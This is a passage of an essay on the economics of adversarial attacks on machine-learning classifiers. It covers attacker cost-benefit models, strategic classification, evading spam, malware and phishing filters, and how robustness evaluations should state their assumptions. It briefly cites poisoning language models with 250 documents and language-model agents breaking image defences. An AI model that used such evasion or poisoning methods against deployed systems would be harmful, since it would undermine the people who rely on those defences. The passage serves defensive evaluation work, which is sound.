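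They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and recommend robust models for them. For Cylance, they consider robust methods one of the only viable options, because anyone could reverse-engineer the product. Their 2023 judgement that poisoning is unrealistic now looks dated, at least for language models. They based it partly on the large amount of data an attacker might have to modify, but Souly and colleagues later poisoned language models with only 250 documents.

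### Attackers who weigh cost against gain

So far p has been a fixed number, but attackers may decide whether to attack after seeing how good the defence is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer responds to the filter. If the filter would block an email, he looks for the lowest-cost changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than he gains when it passes. He won't, for example, edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

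In their model the spammer knows that his altered email will pass. If an attack succeeds only with probability s, costs C and brings in G when it works, the average profit is

sG − C.

Suppose an attack costs 40 and yields 100 if it succeeds. At a success rate of 90%, the attacker earns 90 − 40 = 50 on average. If a better defence cuts the success rate to 30%, he loses 10 on average, so a rational attacker stops, even though the model would still fail 30% of the time under attack. Any success rate below 40% deters him. Reducing it further to 10% would bring no benefit and might make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

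This conclusion is fragile, as some changes to the example show.

| Assumption | Average profit at 90% success | Average profit at 30% success |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | −10 |
| Preparation costs 38 and each attempt costs 2, repeated until one succeeds | 59.8 | 55.3 |
| A tool reduces the cost from 40 to 13 | 77 | 17 |
| Success is worth 500 to the attacker | 410 | 110 |

In the second row, the attacker needs an average of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts, which cost him 6.7 on top of the 38. The defence that protected the model in the original example now reduces his profit by less than 5. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that he knows whether each one worked. Repeated attempts against language-model agents have succeeded less often than independence would imply. The last row could describe a government or a former employee who wants to do damage. Such attackers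 still respond to costs, but a vendor can hardly estimate what success is worth to them.

Hardt and colleagues use the attacker's costs to design the classifier. In their example, a school notices that pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well. If it admits pupils on this basis, parents can buy books just to get their children in. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and admission is worth slightly less than the price of 50 books. A public threshold of 100 would also admit pupils from homes with 51 to 99 books, because their parents would buy the rest. With a threshold of 149, families with 100 books would buy 49 more, but those with 99 would need 50, which would cost more than admission is worth. The school gets the pupils it wanted without keeping the rule secret, though many families that already had 100 books have to buy more that they don't need.

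Hardt and colleagues prove that a classifier can come close to the best possible result when costs have a simple structure, as they do here. On spam reviews from a Brazilian website, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming and the assumed costs contained errors. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient method can find even a locally optimal one, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

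### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

Part of the disagreement is about whose losses count. The attacker in the example stops because he would lose 10, regardless of how much his victim would lose. If he earns 100 by shutting down a hospital that then loses 10,000, the hospital would pay for protection that the vendor sees no reason to provide. Settling this would require knowing how much each successful attack costs the vendor, its customers and third parties, which is hard to find out. *Whose Risks Count?* compared incidents with companies' financial filings, but couldn't tell whether a company that left an incident out of its filings had lost nothing or had not disclosed the loss.

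How quickly attackers adapt matters most for the advice to retrain. If the vendor retrains every 90 days and attackers need two days to find a new evasion, the evasion works for the other 88. If attackers need four months, retraining may stop them altogether. Vendors could measure attackers' speed by recording when they release each version and when they first see it evaded, although they would only see the evasions that something else eventually catches.

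It is also unclear whether automation has made expert attacks quick and cheap. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

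*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes ways to alter malware automatically on a large scale. Language-model agents have since broken some published image defences for a few dollars each, but they had the defences' code, so their results don't measure the cost of attacking a remote service that limits queries. A better test would be to use the newest tools each year to attack the same deployed systems, with the owners' permission, and record the money and working hours needed for the first success.

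Until such data exist, it seems sensible to assume that attackers have full knowledge of any model they can buy or download, and of any model whose failure would be catastrophic. For a hosted model with little at stake, a test that assumes limited knowledge, along with an estimate of costs, may be enough.

### What an evaluation should report

Readers who face different attackers can use the same evaluation if it states its assumptions. A report on the malware filter might include the following results, which are invented for illustration.

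| | Attacker who sees only verdicts | Attacker with a copy of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a chosen malicious program past the filter | The same |
| Knowledge | "Malicious" or "clean" for each file submitted | All parameters and the training method |
| Permitted changes | Any edit that leaves the program working | The same |
| Attempts per program | 100 submissions, 8 hours of an expert's time | Unlimited tests on the copy, 1 submission, 40 hours |
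| Malicious files blocked without an attack | 95% | 95% |
| Malicious files blocked under attack | 70% | 20% |
| Clean files blocked | 1% | 1% |

An evaluation should specify whether the attacker can use any malicious program or must use a particular one, because an attacker who can choose the starting file has an easier task. Gilmer and colleagues ask for this, and for an explanation of why any loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) warn in *AttackBench* that researchers often let one attack query the model more often than another, which can make the comparison unfair. The report should also state whether the testers attacked the model alone or the whole system, including any limits on queries.

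A buyer can then apply her own estimates of an attack's cost and payoff. Suppose an attack costs 40 and yields 100 if it succeeds. An attacker who sees only the filter's verdicts succeeds 30% of the time and loses 10 on average. An attacker with a copy of the filter succeeds 80% of the time and earns 40 on average, so the buyer should ask how hard it is to get a copy. It is probably easy if the vendor sells the filter to the public.
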